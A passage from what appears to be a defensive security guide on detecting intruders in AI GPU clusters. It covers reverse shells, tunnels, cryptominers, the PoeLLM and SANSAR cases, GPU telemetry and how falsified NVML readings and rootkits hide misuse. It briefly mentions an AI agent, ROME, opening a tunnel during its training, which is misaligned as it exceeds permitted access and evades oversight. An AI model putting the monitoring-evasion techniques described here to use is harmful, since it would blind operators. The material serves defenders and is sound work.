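| 23:38:02 | Python starts, with a long encoded string | The shell |
| 23:38:05 | Python connects to an outside address on port 443, with no name lookup beforehand | The shell |
| 23:38:05 | A second shell starts, with its input and output on that connection | Python |
| 23:38:29 | A file called python3 starts from a temporary directory | The second shell |
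| 23:38:40 | Both shells and the first Python process exit | Ray's job runner, for the first shell |

No single row proves much. A Ray job that starts Python and an outbound connection on port 443 are both ordinary. The fourth row is much harder to explain as legitimate activity, and the lineage links it to the program now using the GPUs.

Process lineage can miss an intruder's code when it runs inside an existing process. In the RAGFlow intrusion, the first sign of trouble Microsoft saw was a web request that the server made to an address the intruder had supplied, without starting a child process. The intruder ran code there several days later. An alert triggered only by a shell would have missed the earlier request.

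Process lineage can also point to the wrong person. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) describes a Linux backdoor called "sentinel". With administrator rights, it can pause a running Python program and make that program start the backdoor. The chain of parent processes then leads to a legitimate training script. To find the real cause, an investigator needs a record of the earlier event in which one process took control of another. Debuggers and some profilers use the same mechanism, so that event alone does not prove an intrusion.

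The AI model Claude produced that analysis by examining copies of the program on an isolated machine. The analysis is good evidence of what the program can do, but not of how many machines it has infected.

### Tunnels

A reverse shell gives an intruder access to one machine. A tunnel carries other traffic inside a connection, so the intruder can reach storage, databases and other systems that trust the node. As with a reverse shell, the node opens the connection outward, and the intruder sends requests back through it. A common form is a SOCKS5 proxy, which connects to whatever address the intruder requests.

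Lumen, a telecommunications company, describes a Linux malware family called Showboat that can open a remote shell, transfer files and act as a SOCKS5 proxy. Its known targets are telecommunications firms rather than AI clusters, but the same functions would also be useful to an intruder in an AI cluster. The sentinel backdoor also protects a companion program that scans the local network and opens tunnels.

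A tunnel may never start a shell or any other new program. Investigators can look for one process that holds a long connection to the outside while it opens many short ones to internal machines. The amounts of data on the two sides often roughly match because the process is only relaying it. Flow records, which list each connection's endpoints, duration and volume, can show this pattern even if the traffic is encrypted, but they need to cover traffic inside the cluster as well as at its edge.

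Researchers have good reasons to open tunnels, such as forwarding a port over SSH to see a training dashboard, or editing code on a node through a service that the node connects to. Gradio, a popular tool for building model demonstrations, can create a public link by opening a tunnel from the machine that runs the demonstration. These tunnels usually lead to one program on one machine, while an intruder's tunnel is more likely to reach many. An unapproved tunnel may still be a security problem when a colleague opened it. AI agents can open tunnels too, as one called ROME did during its own training.

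### Miners

Most miners join a pool, a service that divides the work among many machines and shares the earnings. The miner must keep communicating with the pool to receive work and return results, usually through short text messages in a protocol called Stratum. If the messages are unencrypted, a network sensor can recognise the protocol from their format. Many pools also accept encrypted connections on port 443, which ordinary secure websites use. For those connections, the sensor can use only the destination, duration and volume of the traffic.

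Encrypted mining often produces a small, steady flow of data for days. Experiment trackers, which upload a training run's progress to a website, can look much the same. An investigator can tell the two apart by destination if the traffic goes to a known mining pool or tracker. If an intruder has placed a relay between the miner and the pool, however, the records show only an unremarkable server. The investigator then has to check on the host which process holds the connection and who started it.

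Connections to mining pools are still a useful sign of intrusion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports on an intrusion at a LiteLLM gateway connected to Bedrock, Amazon's model service. It quotes one specialist who describes repeated SSH password guessing, repeated connections to a mining pool and a copy of XMRig, an open-source miner, and who says the pattern goes back to at least 2018. Defenders who already have rules for older cloud intrusions should keep running them on AI systems.

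XMRig often mines with the RandomX algorithm, which suits CPUs better than GPUs. An intruder on a GPU node may therefore use only its CPUs, in which case GPU monitoring will show nothing unusual. To mine faster, the intruders in Microsoft's LiteLLM case loaded a kernel module that can change low-level processor settings. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) cites an example policy from Tetragon that monitors kernel modules. An engineer tuning a node may load the same module, but a job's container should rarely have permission to do so.

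The same intruders searched for other people's miners and removed those miners' entries from the machine's list of scheduled tasks. This suggests that another group may have broken in first, or at least that the intruders expected one had. An investigator who finds signs of such a removal should be slow to attribute everything on the node to one group. The edit may also have destroyed the best evidence of when any earlier group arrived, unless a backup or sensor log still has the old list.

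A miner can also reach a node through a model download. According to Rogue Authority, recent builds of sentinel pose as a registry for Ollama, a program that runs models on an organisation's own machines. When a server downloads the fake model, file names inside it make Ollama write a mining library outside its model folder. Model downloads are normal on these servers, but a file that Ollama writes outside that folder deserves an alert.

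### Signs that the intruder expects to come back

Intruders often set up their programs to survive a restart, and sentinel is unusually thorough about this. It installs a system service that restarts one second after it stops, and changes the service's stop signal to one that has no effect on a running program. An administrator who stops the service therefore has to check that the process has gone. A scheduled task also checks every five minutes and restarts the program if it isn't running. Sentinel marks files as immutable too, so even an administrator can't delete them without first removing the mark.

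The program also adds a line near the top of every Python file in the user's home folder to start the backdoor whenever someone runs the file. This method is particularly awkward for AI teams. Many clusters keep home folders on shared storage, and there the altered scripts could start the backdoor on any node that ran them, including one that administrators had just rebuilt.

Sentinel copies itself to folders such as /opt and the user's cache folder, using the name of a running process plus an extra letter. In Rogue Authority's test, it found a process called bwrap and named its copy bwrapd. A rule that covers only the main program directories would miss those copies. A public malware-testing service also rated the file as nearly harmless, because the program quits unless it is started with the arguments it expects. Investigators should save a suspicious process's full command line as well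 as the file, and not treat a clean test result as proof that the file is safe.

Both sentinel's companion program and the intruders in Microsoft's LiteLLM case added SSH keys, which let them log in again without a password. Like most signs on a host, a new key may have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Harmless cause in AI work | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A process has a misleading name | Ray and some inference servers rename their workers so that people can tell them apart | The program file's path and hash, against the approved image |
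| A kernel module for processor settings loads | An engineer is measuring power or tuning performance | Whether the request came from a job's container |
| A new scheduled task appears | A researcher copies checkpoints to storage every night | Whether the task downloads the code it runs |
| A new SSH key appears | A distributed launcher needs to log in to other nodes | Whether the system that configures the nodes has a record of the key |
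| A program kills others by name | A cleanup script removes leftover training processes | Whether the names include known miners |
| One process takes control of another | A developer attaches a debugger to a stuck run | Whether the run's owner confirms it |
| Many Python files change at once | A formatting tool edits their first lines | The differences from the copies in the code repository |
| A node contacts many addresses quickly | A launcher contacts its workers, or a crawler collects training data | Which addresses and ports, and which process |

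### PoeLLM

In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research team, described a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control) that shows how these signs fit together. Kapko (2026), in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, reports that its malware, PoeLLM, had compromised more than 3,400 servers since April. Most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Hundreds of others ran Gotenberg, a PDF converter, or Gitea, a tool for hosting code. Antipov (2026), in *Поэзия*, puts the peak at nearly 800 infected machines active within a day, far below the total for the whole campaign.

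*Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes how researchers found the botnet by following one victim's behaviour. They were investigating a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices, when a compromised machine contacted an unfamiliar server in early June and soon afterwards began scanning the internet for other vulnerable devices. Both actions could be noticed without recognising the malware itself.

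From May, the attacker searched mainly for ports 3000 and 4000, the defaults for Gotenberg and LiteLLM. When a vulnerable server responded, another machine sent it a web request that made it download a file from the control server. In the sample the researchers examined, the request targeted the part of LiteLLM affected by CVE-2026-42271, one of the flaws Microsoft suspects in its own LiteLLM case. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* notes that a fix had been available since April.

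PoeLLM worked out its control server's address from a poem instead of storing the address in its own code. It downloaded the poem, "On the Nature of Connection", from GitHub, where the attacker had placed it in a style file in a copy of the Node.js website's code. The malware took four words from fixed places in the poem and used a built-in dictionary to convert them into the four numbers of an internet address. In one version, "driver" stood for 92, "diode" for 119, "decryption" for 165 and "string" for 74. The attacker could move the botnet to a new server just by editing the poem.

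Antipov counts 11 edits, each with a new address, while Kapko reports at least a dozen changes. The counts may differ because the original poem and 11 edits make 12 versions.

Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that many of the control servers had never appeared in crowd-sourced security tools, and that the address was visible only in the victim's own flow records. So a list of known bad addresses would have been little help at the time. But GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of a file, so anyone with the malware's dictionary can work out both the old addresses and the current one. Organisations that kept their flow records can then search them for connections made months earlier.

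PoeLLM hid its control address well, but much of its other activity remained visible:

- **On the host:** a LiteLLM or Gotenberg server downloaded a file it had no reason to need. The machine then ran XMRig and another miner, Iron.
- **On the network:** infected servers contacted Kryptex, a mining service. Tom's Hardware reports that this was the main thing the first 900 victims had in common.
- **In traffic to other organisations:** some victims scanned for new targets. Antipov adds that the researchers also saw attempts to reach SSH and other login services, though they had not established how far the malware could guess passwords.

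The malware calculated the IP address of its control server, so it did not need a DNS lookup. Cluster nodes often connect to one another by IP address, but an inference server that contacts an outside machine this way is worth checking.

English called the botnet "a private army of AI-enabled proxies" and warned of credential theft and misuse of victims' models. Both are possible because the malware can run commands remotely, but by October the researchers had confirmed only mining and the search for new victims. An organisation that finds PoeLLM on a gateway should still replace the keys the gateway held, because an intruder who could install a miner could also have stolen them.

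### What encryption and fast networks hide

Other malware also uses websites that defenders cannot easily block. Newer builds of sentinel find their control server through verses on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and three of those pages were still online on 1 December 2026. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet that spreads through exposed Docker services and receives commands through the messaging app Telegram. If the connection is encrypted, a network log may show that a node contacted GitHub or Telegram but not which page or message it fetched.

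AI clusters contact GitHub all day to fetch code, so the destination is a weak clue, and the process that made the connection is a better one. A build tool normally downloads from GitHub, but a PDF converter that does so is suspicious. To tell them apart, an investigator has to match the network record to a process on the host by time, addresses and port numbers.

Akamai found malware that tries to hide its control traffic as requests to a legitimate language-model API, which are hard to single out on a cluster that normally makes thousands of them. The malware sent what looked like a block of encoded text instead of a normally formatted message. A gateway that reads requests could detect the difference, but a network sensor that sees only encrypted traffic could not. Operators can reduce the risk by sending all model requests through an approved gateway and blocking direct connections from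 other machines.

Large training jobs often move data between GPU nodes using remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory directly. A program sets up the connection through the kernel, then sends its transfers straight to the adapter without a system call for each one. Falco and Tetragon can record the setup if their rules cover it, but system-call monitoring will not show the individual transfers. Ordinary packet capture on the node and the node's firewall can also miss them.

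An intruder who controls a job could use RDMA to copy a model checkpoint to another node with little trace in the host's network logs. Adapter and switch counters would show how much data moved, but they normally do not identify the process, and training produces enormous volumes of the same kind of traffic. Most clusters keep their RDMA network separate from the internet, so the intruder would usually have to send the checkpoint out of the organisation over an ordinary connection, where flow records can show its size and destination.

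## What accelerator readings reveal

The process records for node 5 show that a program called python3 started during job E and is now using eight GPUs, but they don't show what it is computing. The GPUs' sensors and counters can narrow down the possibilities, provided the intruder has not altered the readings. NVIDIA's NVML library reads the state of each GPU, and NVIDIA's DCGM tools collect readings across a fleet and add more detailed counters.

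| Reading | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (%) | The share of recent time in which the GPU was running any code at all | One small program can produce 100% |
| Memory used (GB) | How much of the GPU's own memory programs have reserved | Many AI programs reserve memory long before they need it |
| Power (W) | The electricity the board draws | It stays well above idle while a program waits |
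| Temperature (°C) | The heat of the chip | It lags behind power and depends on the room and the cooling |
| Clock speeds (MHz) | How fast the processor and the memory run | Clocks can run fast while the GPU does almost nothing |
| PCIe traffic (MB/s) | Data moving between the GPU and the rest of the machine | GPUs often exchange data over a separate link, NVLink |

Most dashboards show utilisation first, and it is the easiest reading to misunderstand. The L40S, for example, has 142 processing blocks, and utilisation would read 100% if a program kept one of them continuously busy. DCGM has a counter that averages activity over all the blocks, and it would read less than 1% for the same program.

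Two programs with the same high utilisation can be doing very different work. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* compares a simulated training load with RowHammer, an attack that repeatedly reads the same rows of memory to corrupt the rows beside them. Both showed about 100% utilisation on an L40S GPU, but the training load drew 349 watts and RowHammer drew 237, because RowHammer spent much of its time waiting for memory.

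Even a full set of readings from a single moment may not show what an accelerator is running. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte moved. In 101 of them, the ratio was within the range for training. The pattern over time is more informative. Training repeats the same cycle thousands of times and pauses to save checkpoints, while the load on an inference server rises and falls with user requests.

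### Comparing readings with the schedule

A busy GPU is suspicious only if no job should be using it, so an investigator needs to know which job was assigned each GPU at each moment. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) took readings every second from 756 GPUs on a university cluster for 31 days, then used timestamps and Slurm's allocation records to match each reading to a job.

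The collector used less than 0.05% of a node's CPU time, and its compressed logs took up 20 to 100 MB per server per day. At that rate, 100 servers would produce at most about 3.7 TB a year, so most organisations can keep the readings for months.

Lei and colleagues were studying energy, so they discarded readings they could not match to a job and let users opt out. A security team should keep the unmatched readings and look at them first. It should not let users opt out, because an intruder could do so to avoid detection.

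Matching was simple on that cluster because Slurm gave each job whole GPUs. If jobs share a GPU, most of these readings cover all of them together. In early trials of the L40S experiment, for example, a supposedly idle GPU showed 99% utilisation because other people's jobs were running on it. On node 5, where Ray's pod always holds all eight GPUs, the auditor has to use Ray's job list instead of Kubernetes' records.

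The opposite mismatch, in which a GPU has a job but appears to do nothing, is usually innocent. Among jobs that lasted at least two hours, Lei and colleagues found that the GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the allocated time, for instance because a job was still downloading a model. For another 15%, a program was loaded but showed almost no activity, a state they call "execution-idle". In their example, an L40S drew about 110 watts in this state and 35 watts with no program loaded. Nearly half of the execution-idle periods followed a PCIe transfer and another 17% followed network activity, which suggests that many of the programs were waiting for data.

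If a GPU is busy and has a job assigned, the best comparison is with earlier runs of the same program on the same GPU model. For example, a nightly training job might normally use 70 GB of memory and drop to low power every half hour while it saves a checkpoint. If one night it uses 6 GB and never drops to low power, someone may have replaced the program, or the owner may have switched to a smaller model and turned off checkpoints while testing it. Investigators can use the GPU readings to find the job they should ask about, then check the code repository and image digest to learn which explanation is right. This method is least useful for people who experiment most, because a new research job has no earlier runs to compare.

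### Detectors built to find miners

Researchers tried to detect cryptomining from hardware readings well before AI clusters became common targets. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) used the CPU's hardware performance counters (HPC), which record events such as failed cache lookups. They recorded 28 kinds of event as two laptops mined 11 cryptocurrencies or did 11 other demanding tasks, such as video encoding and gaming.

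A miner repeats one calculation endlessly, which leaves a regular pattern in the counters. The classifier separated mining from the other tasks almost perfectly, even with only five seconds of data. However, a profile built on one processor model did not work on another, and the tests did not include mining on GPUs.

*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) tested GPU mining on one consumer card, using ordinary mining programs in place of malware. The miners kept the GPU about 92% busy on average, but so did some legitimate programs, so Tanana's detector also checked for a steady load and nearly full GPU memory. It caught eight of ten miner configurations and wrongly flagged a benchmark, one of five legitimate programs tested. These samples are too small to give reliable detection or false-positive rates.

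The bigger problem for an AI cluster is that a lot of AI work also produces a steady load and nearly full memory. The simulated training load on the L40S stayed at 99.7% utilisation throughout, and inference servers commonly reserve most of a GPU's memory when they start. The legitimate programs Tanana tested were benchmarks, games, 3D software and a video, so the paper doesn't establish whether the method could find a miner running alongside AI training.

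### An experiment with a stand-in miner

The L40S experiment, from November 2026, appears to offer a much simpler way to spot a miner. It took readings ten times a second during five-minute recordings of six workloads:

| Workload | Average power | Reported utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 45 W | 0% |
| Simulated training | 349 W | 99.7% |
| Simulated inference, with pauses between batches | Under 90 W | 0% |
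| Stand-in for a miner | 87 W | 0% |
| Repeated copying from the GPU to main memory | 34 W | 0% |
| RowHammer | 237 W | 100% |

The stand-in miner showed raised power and fast clocks but zero utilisation. The paper calls this combination "uncharacteristic of any legitimate workload class" and attributes it to mining code that the utilisation counter misses. If the paper were right, defenders could find miners with a one-line rule that checks for this combination.

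But the test program had no mining mode, and according to the paper, the stand-in for a miner ran the same matrix multiplication as the training workload. The same calculation therefore produced readings of 99.7% in one recording and 0% in the other. The paper mentions a difference in how the GPU scheduled the work, but the reading counts any running code, so a continuous multiplication should produce a reading close to 100% regardless of scheduling. More likely, the program was loaded but did almost no computing during the 0% recording.

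Measurements by Lei and colleagues support this explanation. They use the term "execution-idle" for a GPU that has a program loaded and draws raised power but shows almost no activity, and they found this state in ordinary training and inference jobs on all six types of GPU they studied. An alert based on the stand-in's readings would go off all day on their cluster. It could also miss real miners, since those in Tanana's tests kept the GPU very busy.

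The copying workload has similar problems. It was meant to imitate the theft of model weights by continuously copying 1 GB at a time out of the GPU. The paper's suggested warning sign is power below idle together with raised PCIe traffic. But the recorded traffic averaged only 603 KB a second. At that rate, a single 1 GB copy would take nearly half an hour, and the recording lasted five minutes, so either the counter was wrong or very little was copied. The simulated inference also sent slightly more data than the copying did. Even a correct measurement would be hard to use as a sign of theft, because a training job copies weights from the GPU to main memory whenever it saves a checkpoint.

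The experiment shows that some workloads with similar utilisation draw different amounts of power, at least on one GPU model with no other jobs sharing the GPU. Researchers would need to repeat it with real mining programs, real training and inference, and several GPU models before anyone uses its results to detect miners.

### A classifier that recognises training

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a much larger test of whether a regulator or cloud provider could detect model training on a GPU without seeing the code, data or weights. They recorded nine NVML signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation (the share of time spent reading or writing memory), memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction.

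Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, including 36 of cryptocurrency mining. They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. The researchers used all the windows from a run either to build the classifier or to test it, so similarities between windows from the same run could not inflate its score.

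The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training. Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline for undisguised work, but the number of runs behind them shows that they cover almost the whole collection, which contains 421 disguised training runs. Disguise reduced detection to 43% for the hardest kind when the classifier had not been trained on it, but the classifier caught every kind it had been trained on.

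The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on which GPU models supplied the data used to build it. A classifier built on data from one data-centre GPU model was more than 90% accurate on other data-centre models. When Rahman and Tajdari built it on a consumer GPU and tested it on a data-centre GPU, accuracy often fell below 50%, worse than a coin toss. Combining data from eight GPU models brought accuracy on the ninth to at least 99.4% for undisguised work. A defender should therefore build baselines from several GPU models and be wary of a detector tested only on consumer GPUs.

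A test on one desktop computer also compared NVML's power figures with a meter at the wall socket. Across 13 ordinary workloads, including idle, each extra watt NVML reported corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Some other runs that also kept the CPU busy drew 180 to 230 watts more at the wall than NVML reported for the GPU, while the gap for ordinary AI and scientific work was 68 to 80 watts. A server's power meter could therefore help reveal a miner that uses only the CPU. But even for ordinary work, the wall readings typically differed by 38 watts from those predicted from NVML's figures, so the comparison would not reveal a small discrepancy.

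These methods detect training, which is not evidence of an intrusion. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would label an intruder's training run on stolen GPUs "training", just as it would the owner's training jobs. It would label an intruder's cryptocurrency miner "not training", along with idle GPUs, video rendering and the company's own chatbot. A defender therefore could not use the label to determine who had permission to use the GPU.

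The classifier could still help if the defender compares its output with the approved job. Rahman and Tajdari also describe a two-stage version that first separates machine learning from other work, then separates training from inference. If a GPU is scheduled to train a language model but the first stage classifies its work as something other than machine learning, someone should look at that job. The 98.2% figure comes from a test of distinguishing training from everything else, so it does not measure how well this would work for miners.

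### Why an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms

Training runs made up more than half of Rahman and Tajdari's collection, but malicious jobs are rare on a real cluster. This changes how likely an alert is to be correct. Suppose that a cluster runs 10,000 jobs in a month, five of them malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 3% of the innocent ones.

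On average, the detector flags 4.75 of the 5 malicious jobs (0.95 × 5) and about 300 of the 9,995 innocent ones (0.03 × 9,995), so only about 5 of the roughly 305 alerts are real. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, analysts will spend about 100 hours on them, and they may stop looking carefully after the first hundred false alarms.

Now suppose that they have a second, independent signal that catches 90% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and that they check only the jobs that both signals flag:

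| | Malicious jobs flagged | Innocent jobs flagged | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 4.75 | 300 | 1.6% |
| Both signals | 4.3 | 3 | 59% |

The analysts now have about seven alerts, four of them real, and can check them in an afternoon, but they catch about 86% of malicious jobs instead of 95%. A team that can't accept the extra misses could first check the jobs that both signals flag, then work through the rest of the 305 as time allows.

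The calculation counts jobs, but a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's labels every 30-second window. An hour contains 120 such windows, or more if they overlap. If each of the 120 had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, 97% of innocent one-hour jobs would trigger at least one. In practice, errors tend to cluster in a few unusual jobs, so the share would be lower. An operator should still require several suspicious windows before raising an alert, and should measure the false alarm rate for whole jobs.

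### When two signals are not independent

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that an innocent job that sets off the first signal is no more likely than any other innocent job to set off the second. The same must be true of malicious jobs.

Power and temperature fail this test because the chip heats up when it draws more power. Signals from different systems can also fail it if they share an innocent cause. A researcher trying new software may produce unusual GPU readings, start unfamiliar processes and contact an address that nobody else on the cluster uses. If half of the 300 innocent jobs flagged by the first signal also set off the second, the analysts would have about 150 false alarms alongside their four real ones. An operator can find the true figure by counting how many of the jobs that the first signal wrongly flagged last month also set off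 the second.

An intruder who tampers with NVML may silence at once every alarm that relies on it, so it makes sense to look for a second signal that does not depend on the node's software.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. From 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly during weight updates, which are limited by memory speed.

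Tanana describes MagTracer, a magnetic sensor built specifically to find miners. In tests on 14 GPU models, it caught more than 98% of mining, with false alarms below 0.7%. An intruder who breaks in over the internet can't change what either kind of sensor measures, but somebody has to install and maintain sensors throughout the data centre.

The external probe and NVML's power reading both depend on the current the GPU draws, so a harmless job with an unusual power pattern may look suspicious in both. The probe is therefore most useful for checking whether NVML's readings are genuine. To reduce false alarms, it is better to combine GPU readings with a different kind of evidence, such as whether the job has an approved image or its process is connected to a mining pool.

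### Intruders who run AI models

A cryptomining detector checks for one calculation repeated continuously. It is not built to detect an intruder who uses stolen GPUs to run AI models, which is what the owner bought them to do.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers a case of this kind. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google saw suspected activity by a group it calls UNC6508, which was apparently running open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, inside cloud environments it had broken into. The group has alleged links to China and has targeted academic, medical and military research institutions.

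An AI company can watch how customers use its models and close the accounts of those who use them for hacking. An intruder who runs a downloaded model on someone else's GPUs gets free computing and avoids that scrutiny. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) explains that the hackers used their victims' computing power while reducing outside monitoring. The victim may then be the only one able to notice the misuse.

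The public evidence for the case is thin. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* presents the activity as established, while SiliconANGLE calls it suspected. Gizmodo quotes Google as saying that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", which could equally describe early experiments or a working operation. Neither article mentions which models the group ran, on how many GPUs or for how long, so the case can't show what such an intrusion looks like in GPU readings.

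SiliconANGLE also describes a separate April case in which an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to create powerful GPU machines at the victim's expense. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* adds that the attacker then tried to obtain more GPU capacity. GPU monitoring may not help here, because machines an intruder creates may not run the owner's monitoring software. The cloud account's audit log and bill are better places to look, as are any requests to raise the account's GPU limit that no one on staff remembers making.

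If an intruder runs inference on the owner's existing machines, the classifiers described above could identify the workload correctly and still raise no alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's would label it "not training", and Gargiulo and Kulp's would label it "inference". The defender has to find out whether anyone approved inference on that GPU. If the GPU serves the organisation's own chatbot, its activity should roughly follow the requests in the gateway's log. Bursts of work at 3 a.m. with no matching requests are worth checking, though a developer may be sending test requests straight to the server.

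Node 5 shows how these comparisons work together. Its readings, again invented, are similar on all eight GPUs:

| Time | GPU readings | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| 23:38 to 23:58 | No memory in use, idle power | The node downloads 400 GB from a public model library |
| 23:58 to 00:03 | Memory in use rises to 60 GB per GPU, with heavy PCIe traffic | The process called python3 reads the downloaded files |
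| 00:03 to 02:00 | Memory stays at 60 GB, while power jumps irregularly between 110 and 400 watts | Ray lists no job, and the gateway has sent no requests to node 5 |

A miner would normally have started sooner and held a steadier load. These readings look much more like those of a server that loaded a large model and is answering requests as they arrive. Similar readings would be routine on a GPU assigned to the company's chatbot. But on node 5, the program was launched from a reverse shell and no approved job explains it, so the auditor can be fairly confident that an intruder is running a model.

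The readings can't show what the intruder is asking the model to do. The downloaded files should identify the model, but the latest prompts and answers may exist only in the memory of the running process. An administrator who kills the process to free the GPUs would destroy those prompts and answers.

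## When monitoring is falsified or switched off

The GPU readings on node 5 were genuine, so the auditor could use them to tell a model server from a miner. An intruder with administrator rights can change such readings before they reach a dashboard, or stop them. Where the intruder interfered determines which readings a defender can still trust.

### From the chip to the dashboard

Sensors on the GPU board measure current and temperature, and counters on the chip record its activity. The driver, which runs inside the operating system's kernel, passes these values to programs through the NVML library. Engineers usually view them with the nvidia-smi command. Both nvidia-smi and Ray's dashboard rely on NVML.

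Across a fleet, DCGM gathers the values on each node, and a program called DCGM Exporter publishes them over the network. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*, the exporter by default collects new readings every 30 seconds and publishes them on port 9400. A database such as Prometheus fetches and stores the readings, and a program such as Grafana charts them.

Le's *GPU Vulnerabilities* describes a small setup at UMass Boston in which the exporter reads the GPU cluster, Prometheus runs on a separate virtual machine, and a third machine displays the charts. In this setup, an intruder who takes over a GPU node can falsify the readings that node sends from then on but can't edit those Prometheus has already stored.

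| Step | Who could alter or stop the reading |
|---|---|
| Chip and board | Someone who can replace the GPU's firmware or tamper with the hardware |
| Driver | Anyone with administrator rights on the node, by loading code into the kernel |
| NVML | Anyone who can replace the library or make a program load a different copy |
| DCGM and its exporter | An administrator of the node or the cluster, or someone who can crash the exporter over the network |
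| Database | Its administrators, and anyone who can edit its list of nodes |
| Dashboard | Anyone who can edit the charts or the alert rules |

A false value that enters at the NVML library looks normal at every later step. Comparing nvidia-smi with a Grafana chart is a weak check because both normally depend on NVML.

Who can stop the exporter depends on how the operator installed it. NVIDIA's *Install DCGM Exporter* lists methods for running it under the node's own service manager, a container runtime or Kubernetes. Someone who removes a Kubernetes-managed exporter through the API server may leave an entry in the Kubernetes audit log, but an administrator who stops a service directly on a node leaves no such entry.

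An intruder could also remove a single reading and leave the rest. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, the exporter publishes only the fields selected in its configuration, and a selected field may still be missing if the GPU, driver or permissions don't support it. If power readings vanish from one node, an investigator should check for both configuration changes and a recent driver update.

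### SANSAR's invented readings

Elastic Security Labs documented a case of falsified GPU readings in late October 2026. The intruders, whom Elastic tracks as REF3364, used a mining toolkit called SANSAR. According to The Hacker News, they entered through an exposed Ray job agent and submitted jobs that ran nvidia-smi and sent a list of the machine's GPUs to an outside server. They then submitted a Python job that opened a reverse shell and added an SSH key so they could log in again.

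After gaining administrator rights, the intruders installed a rootkit that hid selected processes, folders and network connections. They also added a loader for it to the initramfs, the temporary file system that Linux loads into memory early in boot, so the rootkit could return whenever the machine started from that boot image.

The intruders also installed an altered NVML layer. It reported GPU utilisation as 0%, removed information about processes, and replaced temperature readings with random values between 36 and 46°C and power readings with random values between 100 and 200 watts. With these false readings in place, the toolkit could run one miner on the CPUs and another on the GPUs. Its controller received commands over Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. A separate backdoor looked up its server's address in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain.

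The attacker ran the GPU inventory and the reverse shell before installing the rootkit, so the rootkit could not have hidden them at the time. Ray's job history would show both jobs unless the head node had lost it, and any process records already sent to another machine would survive.

Later steps left signs too:

- **In the kernel:** the rootkit was a module called acpi_thermal_mgr, which sounds like part of the cooling system. The intruders built it with DKMS, a standard tool for compiling kernel modules on the machine that will use them. NVIDIA's driver often comes through DKMS as well, so a build is normal during a driver update but needs an explanation at other times.
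- **On the disk:** the boot image changed, and a new folder appeared under /opt. The rootkit may hide the folder from anyone who looks for it on the running machine.
- **On the network:** a compute node contacted Tor and an Ethereum service. A few researchers have a reason to do either, but a training job rarely does.

Investigators can also detect the invented readings by how they vary. If the layer draws a new temperature for each reading, evenly across the range, successive readings will differ by more than three degrees on average. The temperature of a real GPU under steady load changes much less in 30 seconds, and it rises and falls with the GPU's power. SANSAR's random temperature and power readings would not be correlated.

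A GPU drawing 150 watts at zero utilisation is not suspicious by itself, because it may be execution-idle, with a program loaded but inactive. If no program is loaded, its power draw should normally fall further.

DCGM Exporter also publishes a running total of the energy each GPU has used. Dividing the increase by the elapsed time gives the GPU's average power. If the total rises by 300 kilojoules in ten minutes, the GPU has averaged 500 watts, and power readings that average 150 watts can't be right. The Hacker News doesn't list this total among the values SANSAR changed, but an intruder who can alter one NVML value can probably alter another. A mismatch between the total and the power readings is therefore stronger evidence of tampering than a match is of accurate readings.

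This disguise suits a node that should be idle, because a researcher running a training job on the same GPUs would soon question a dashboard stuck at 0%. Intruders may also disguise their malware as a monitoring tool. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a cryptominer installed on image-generation servers along with a backdoor, which was disguised as a "GPU Performance Monitor" and downloaded the malware again every six hours.

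### ShadowRay's zero reading

The evidence of falsification in ShadowRay 2.0 is weaker. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that the attackers hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. In one observation, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied.

The memory figure is good evidence that a program had reserved space on the GPU, but an idle program can also reserve space. A program that works in short bursts can also show 0% utilization if the reading is taken between bursts.

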